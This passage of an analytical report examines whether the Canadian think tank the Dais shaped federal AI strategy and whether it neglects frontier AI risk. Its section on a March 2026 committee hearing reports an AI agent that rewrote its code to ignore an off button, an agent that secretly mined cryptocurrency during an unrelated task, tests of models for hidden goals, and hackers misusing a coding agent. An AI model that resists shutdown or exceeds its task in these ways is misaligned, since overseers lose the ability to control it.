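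No official text found so far credits the Dais with the idea. The chapter of *AI for All* on privacy, online safety and AI safety does not mention the Dais. Solomon credited the public consultation and the task force collectively in his foreword. The search did not cover Hansard (the official record of parliamentary debates) or committee reports, either of which could cite the Dais.

### Why a matching request is weak evidence

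When the government does what an organization asked for, the request may have helped. Whether it did depends on what the government would have done without it. If dozens of others were asking for the same thing, the government would probably have done much the same, so the match is weak evidence that any one of them had influence.

The demand for an independent AI commissioner was common. When Andrey raised it with the industry committee, he began with "as my colleagues have said", because other witnesses had already made the point. The request to define high-impact systems was also popular, but with business executives, who had complained that leaving the definition to regulations created uncertainty. Champagne could have written his list for them, and he announced it before he had the Dais's 2023 submission. The 2022 report, however, came out early enough to have influenced the list.

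The government may have influenced the Dais's proposal to use existing laws, rather than the other way around. The Dais noted in its submission that the government had already signalled that AIDA would not return. Two business figures on the task force, Joelle Pineau of Cohere and Daniel Debow of Build Canada, also wanted Ottawa to rely on existing laws. Debow wanted to avoid new regulation, whereas the Dais also wanted new privacy and online safety laws. Any of them could have influenced the government's position, or the government could have reached it independently.

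Similar wording can also suggest influence where there was none. Both the Dais's submission and *AI for All* state that Canada ranked 44th in AI training in a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, but officials could have found that figure in the survey itself. The Dais also proposed an AI "grand challenge" with clear goals, and the strategy launched an AI Missions Program that starts with $200 million for health. This is a closer match than most, but the Dais based its idea on existing "moonshot" policies, which officials could have known about.

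The Dais asked early and repeatedly for some of what the government later proposed, but the record does not show that the government acted because the Dais had asked. Stronger evidence of influence would be an official document that cites the Dais, a clause that adopts an unusual proposal from the Dais, or an official's account of how its advice changed a draft. The record contains none of these.

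## Does the Dais neglect the risks of frontier AI?

A brief search of the web and the news found no one who has accused the Dais by name of neglecting frontier AI risk, though it may have missed a critic. Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models, either through misuse or because people lose control of them. The charge of neglect fits a wider Canadian dispute about whether AI policy should prioritize harms that people already suffer, such as deepfakes and discrimination, over dangers that could be much larger but are harder to demonstrate.

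That dispute intensified in the autumn of 2026. In September, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that the heads of some of the biggest AI companies were calling for action, which US President Donald Trump vehemently opposed. A week later, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). At a policy summit in Ottawa in November, Craig Scott argued for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and he expanded that argument in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (2026).

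### What the Dais works on

Applied to the Dais, the criticism would be that it concentrates on present-day harms and ignores frontier risk. The first half is only partly true, because the Dais works more on how Canada can use and profit from AI than on any kind of harm. Its list *Existing Dais AI Work*, which runs into 2026, has 29 entries under eight headings. Six are under safety and public trust, and four are under security. The other 19 cover adoption (six), skills (four), research talent (three), and commercialization, company growth and computing infrastructure (two each).

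The six safety entries are the AIDA submission, studies of content labels and young people's privacy, a survey of online harms, a newspaper article on AI and art, and an unpublished paper whose content is unknown. Judging by their titles, the security entries are about an Ontario bill, cybersecurity companies, crypto-asset trading and elections. No title on the list mentions frontier models, catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

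The Dais's two submissions to Ottawa are better evidence than titles, which are a crude guide to content. The Dais and its McGill partner wrote the first in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch, but did not discuss general-purpose models, catastrophic misuse or loss of control. They did ask for a ban on the "design, development, and use" of systems that pose unacceptable risks. That wording is broad enough to cover a dangerous model before its release, but their examples were systems that exploit children or people with disabilities, and social scoring by public authorities.

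By the time of the Dais's second submission, in 2025, CAISI had existed for about a year. The submission did not mention CAISI or discuss the testing of frontier models. It described OpenAI as a company that Canadians distrust and a foreign supplier that Canada could come to depend on, but it did not consider what future models might be able to do. It came closest to doing so in a brief recommendation to take part in the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, through which developers of advanced AI report on how they manage risk.

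The Dais left frontier risk out of its advice to the government on AI law and strategy, but this doesn't prove that it considers the risk unimportant. Its website counts very powerful AI among "runaway technologies", and it may have covered the subject in 2026 publications that the search did not cover.

### Two studies of present-day harm

The Dais's research on online harms shows the advantage of working on problems that already exist. In *Human or AI?*, Lockhart and Tessono (2025) tested whether labels help people recognize AI-generated posts. Between September and November 2024, they recruited 2,472 Canadian residents aged 16 and over. A browser extension copied the first 50 posts from each participant's Facebook feed, and they inserted two AI-generated posts into the copy. They randomly assigned participants to see those two posts with no label, with a small label, or behind a full-screen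 warning that stayed until the participant removed it.

The small label had no significant effect. The full-screen warning reduced the share of people who remembered seeing the first post from 46 to 39 percent, and the second from 67 to 43 percent. Among people who saw the posts, neither label changed how many believed them or would share them. Sixty percent of the full-screen group thought their label was effective, against 39 percent of the small-label group. The figure was also 39 percent among people who had seen no label.

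The Dais later told the government that effective labels reduce engagement. The experiment supports the narrower claim that fewer people notice a post when it is covered. The sample included only people who had a Facebook account and used Chrome on a desktop computer, so the results may not hold for phones or other platforms.

The other study, The Dais' *Survey of Online Harms in Canada 2025* (2025), was the sixth in a series. According to Pollara's *The Dais (TMU) releases Sixth National Survey on Online Harms* (2025), the polling firm interviewed 2,502 residents aged 16 and over in late January 2025. Sixty-seven percent said they saw deepfakes or other synthetic media at least a few times a year, up from 60 percent the year before, and 30 percent saw them several times a week. Five percent said someone had shared intimate images of them without their consent. Sixty-nine percent wanted the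 government to require platforms to act responsibly.

Reported exposure to deepfakes differed between the two studies. One in five participants in the label study said they saw deepfakes several times a day, but only 9 percent of respondents in the survey a few months later said they saw them daily. The label study's participants may have spent more time online. People also can't report a deepfake that fooled them, so neither study measures actual exposure.

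Even so, researchers can count present-day harms and track them from year to year, which nobody can yet do for loss of control. This could be a defence of the Dais's focus, although neither submission makes that argument. The defence is limited, because a harm that is easy to count may be smaller than one that is not. The survey's published results also include no question about catastrophic risk, so they can't show which danger Canadians consider more urgent.

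The Dais has given other reasons for acting now. It called emerging AI harms "a clear and present danger to people, institutions and democracy" and argued that they probably explain why Canadians distrust AI. *Calls for government action grow as online harms rise* added that action is especially urgent for groups that encounter more hate speech, including young people, recent immigrants and people with disabilities. These are good reasons to address present-day harms, but they don't justify leaving frontier risk out of a national strategy.

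### Should the law regulate uses or capabilities?

AI Governance and Safety Canada, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié's advocacy group, wanted AIDA to cover more than the Dais did. The industry minister's amendments would have defined high-impact systems by their use, such as hiring or policing. The group's *Feedback on the Minister's amendments and updated recommendations* (2024) objected that some capabilities are dangerous whatever the system is used for. Its examples were a system that modifies itself without instruction and one that actively deceives people.

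Dangerous capabilities can emerge during research, before a developer has decided what to sell. A law that applies only to products on the market would apply too late, and could miss models that developers release openly without selling. The group therefore wanted AIDA to list dangerous capabilities as well as uses, and to cover research and open-source development.

The Dais also criticized AIDA for overlooking the development stage, but for different reasons. It was concerned about companies training facial recognition on photographs used without consent, and about the trauma of workers who label violent content. Its amendments would have made AIDA stricter on many systems, but would not necessarily have covered a model that could deceive its testers.

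The two organizations agreed about oversight. Both thought the industry minister had a conflict of interest and wanted the law to cover government use of AI. AI Governance and Safety Canada also welcomed new powers for the commissioner to audit companies and test their systems. Nicolas Papernot, co-director of CAISI's research programme, wants outside researchers to be able to probe powerful models before attackers do, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*.

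This suggests another defence of the Dais, also an inference, which is that an independent regulator with the power to audit would help with both kinds of risk. That is true of the regulator but less true of its audits, because checking a hiring tool for bias does not show an auditor whether a general-purpose model can help someone attack a power grid. The regulator would need a mandate to look for dangerous capabilities and staff who know how to do it, and the Dais did not specifically ask for either.

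### What members of Parliament heard in March 2026

Members of Parliament heard the case for urgency at the industry committee's meeting on 9 March 2026, where nobody mentioned the Dais. Tessari L'Allié told them that AI agents, systems that do tasks on a computer with little supervision, had recently become much more capable. He said that hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data on more than 100 million people from Mexican government systems. He also described an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that had secretly mined cryptocurrency while working on an unrelated task.

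He wanted an immediate moratorium on the latest agents and wanted Canada to start talks on an international treaty. He also proposed that Ottawa monitor agents on Canadian networks, prepare ways to shut them down and rehearse for large attacks.

David Duvenaud, who had led a team at Anthropic that tested whether its models could pursue hidden goals, agreed that there is a serious risk of people losing control of very capable models. But he said safety mechanisms were adequate "for now", because the models of the time couldn't carry out a long-term plan to take over. He thought models with that ability were probably six to 18 months away.

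Tessari L'Allié saw warning signs already. He described an experiment by the group Palisade Research in which an AI agent had to patrol an area with a robot dog. Pressing the off button often failed to stop the robot because the agent had rewritten its code to ignore the button. He called such incidents precursors to agents that could permanently evade human control, though he thought those agents probably did not exist yet. If his accounts are accurate, frontier risk is harder to treat as purely hypothetical than it was in 2023, when the Dais wrote about AIDA.

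Duvenaud spent most of his testimony on work, a subject the Dais has studied closely. The Dais found that 59 percent of federal public servants are in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 29 percent of all Canadian workers. It recommended training, long-term planning and discussions with unions to help workers through the transition. Duvenaud doubted that the transition would lead to anything stable. He expected AI eventually to outperform people in new jobs as well as old ones, and governments to become less responsive to citizens whose labour they no longer needed. He admitted that the timing was hard to predict. But if he is right, the Dais has underestimated the danger even in one of its main areas of research.

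The Dais wants citizens' assemblies and advisory boards to help shape AI policy. Tessari L'Allié supported a broad public discussion about jobs. But he thought safety was moving too fast for one, and said the government should act first and explain later. His approach would be quicker, but Canadians would have to trust decisions they had no part in, and the Dais blames the failure of earlier AI legislation partly on poor consultation. Another witness, law professor Teresa Scassa, was closer to the Dais. She thought the national strategy should go ahead, but wanted the government to keep consulting and educating the public.

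Duvenaud's views also partly support the Dais's priorities. He said that all the important developers of human-level AI were essentially in the United States, and thought Canada's role was to build a coalition of middle powers. However, Ottawa can pass privacy and online safety laws on its own, and the provinces can set rules for schools and their own public services. The Dais has made part of this argument, by recommending existing institutions as a faster route to regulation and by calling deepfakes and child protection "immediate challenges". The comparison with frontier risk is an inference. It is also limited, because Canada could monitor agents and plan for emergencies without an international treaty.

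### Who would be responsible for general-purpose models?

The Dais's 2025 proposal to rely on existing regulators is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because regulators usually deal with a sector or a type of conduct. A bank regulator can examine a bank's use of AI, and the Privacy Commissioner can examine how a developer collects personal data. But a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector, and its most dangerous capabilities may appear before anyone uses it.

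At the March hearing, Scassa described broader gaps in this approach. Many of Canada's AI rules are voluntary and lack oversight. Existing regulators may need new legal powers and more resources, and businesses and the public have trouble finding out which rules apply. She proposed a national body to coordinate the rules and give people somewhere to take their concerns about AI.

The Dais anticipated some of this when it asked for regulators to have more resources and to cooperate formally. But it did not say who should be responsible if every regulator concluded that frontier models were outside its mandate.

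The Tumbler Ridge case shows how the problem can arise even with a present-day harm. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in the British Columbia town. *AI strategy includes few measures to head off harms, critics warn* (Osman, 2026) reported that the shooter had exchanged concerning messages with ChatGPT. Bill C-34 would address part of this problem by giving chatbot providers duties towards users in crisis. However, it would treat OpenAI as a chatbot provider and would not make any regulator responsible for checking a new model's dangerous capabilities before release.

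The minister's amendments to AIDA would have gone further by adding specific duties for general-purpose systems, which AI Governance and Safety Canada considered proportionate, and a power to order companies to stop operating a system. The group still thought the amendments left out too much research and open-source work. When AIDA died, Canada lost its most developed proposal for regulating general-purpose systems, and the Dais's 2025 submission offered no replacement.

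### Can the Dais leave frontier risk to others?

One defence of the Dais is that a small think tank can't study everything, so it can reasonably specialize in adoption, skills and online harms. CAISI's mandate includes advanced AI, and Mila has far more technical expertise than the Dais. This defence is also an inference, since neither submission explains the omission that way.

The division of labour may be less complete than it looks. CAISI also funds work on present-day harms, and it can't regulate. Soon after CAISI launched, da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024), in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, urged it to "focus primarily on the most severe global-scale risks". They accepted that other AI risks deserve attention, but argued that countries can address the most severe ones only by working together. Both work at the Centre for International Governance Innovation,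 which took part in the Dais's AIDA roundtable.

Da Mota and Cass-Beggs also wanted some of CAISI's research to draw on law and the social sciences. Computer scientists can test whether a model is dangerous, but somebody also has to work out who should decide whether a company may develop it and how much risk the public should accept. The Dais already studies such questions about institutions, accountability and public consent in other areas of AI.

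Specialization is a good defence of a study of Facebook labels but a weaker one of the 2025 submission, in which the Dais offered a "roadmap" for the whole national strategy and covered nonprofit training, women's participation in the technology workforce and small nuclear reactors. Even without its own frontier research, the Dais could have recommended that the government strengthen CAISI or name a regulator for general-purpose models.
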